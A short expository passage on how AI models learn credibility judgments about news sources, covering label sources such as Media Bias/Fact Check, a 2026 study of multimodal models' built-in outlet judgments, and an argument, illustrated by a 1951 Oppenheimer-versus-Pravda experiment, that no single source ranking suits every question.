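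A model trained to judge sources inherits the mistakes in its labels. Su and colleagues took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a hand-made list of about 150 sites, and rules based on domain endings such as .gov. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text already carry credibility judgments about news outlets, so leaving out the labels doesn't make a model neutral. The study compared those judgments with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for eight outlets, and its authors call the ratings contested and centered on the English-speaking world. A company can correct a mistaken source weight in a ranker by editing a number, but a judgment learned in training is harder to locate and may require more training to remove.

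Schuster and colleagues argue that no single ranking of sources would suit every question. Governments and newspapers can be influenced by the interests they are supposed to check, and an individual can know more than an institution. In a 1951 experiment they cite, Americans reading about atomic submarines found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas a model that had learned to rank newspapers above individuals would have chosen *Pravda*.
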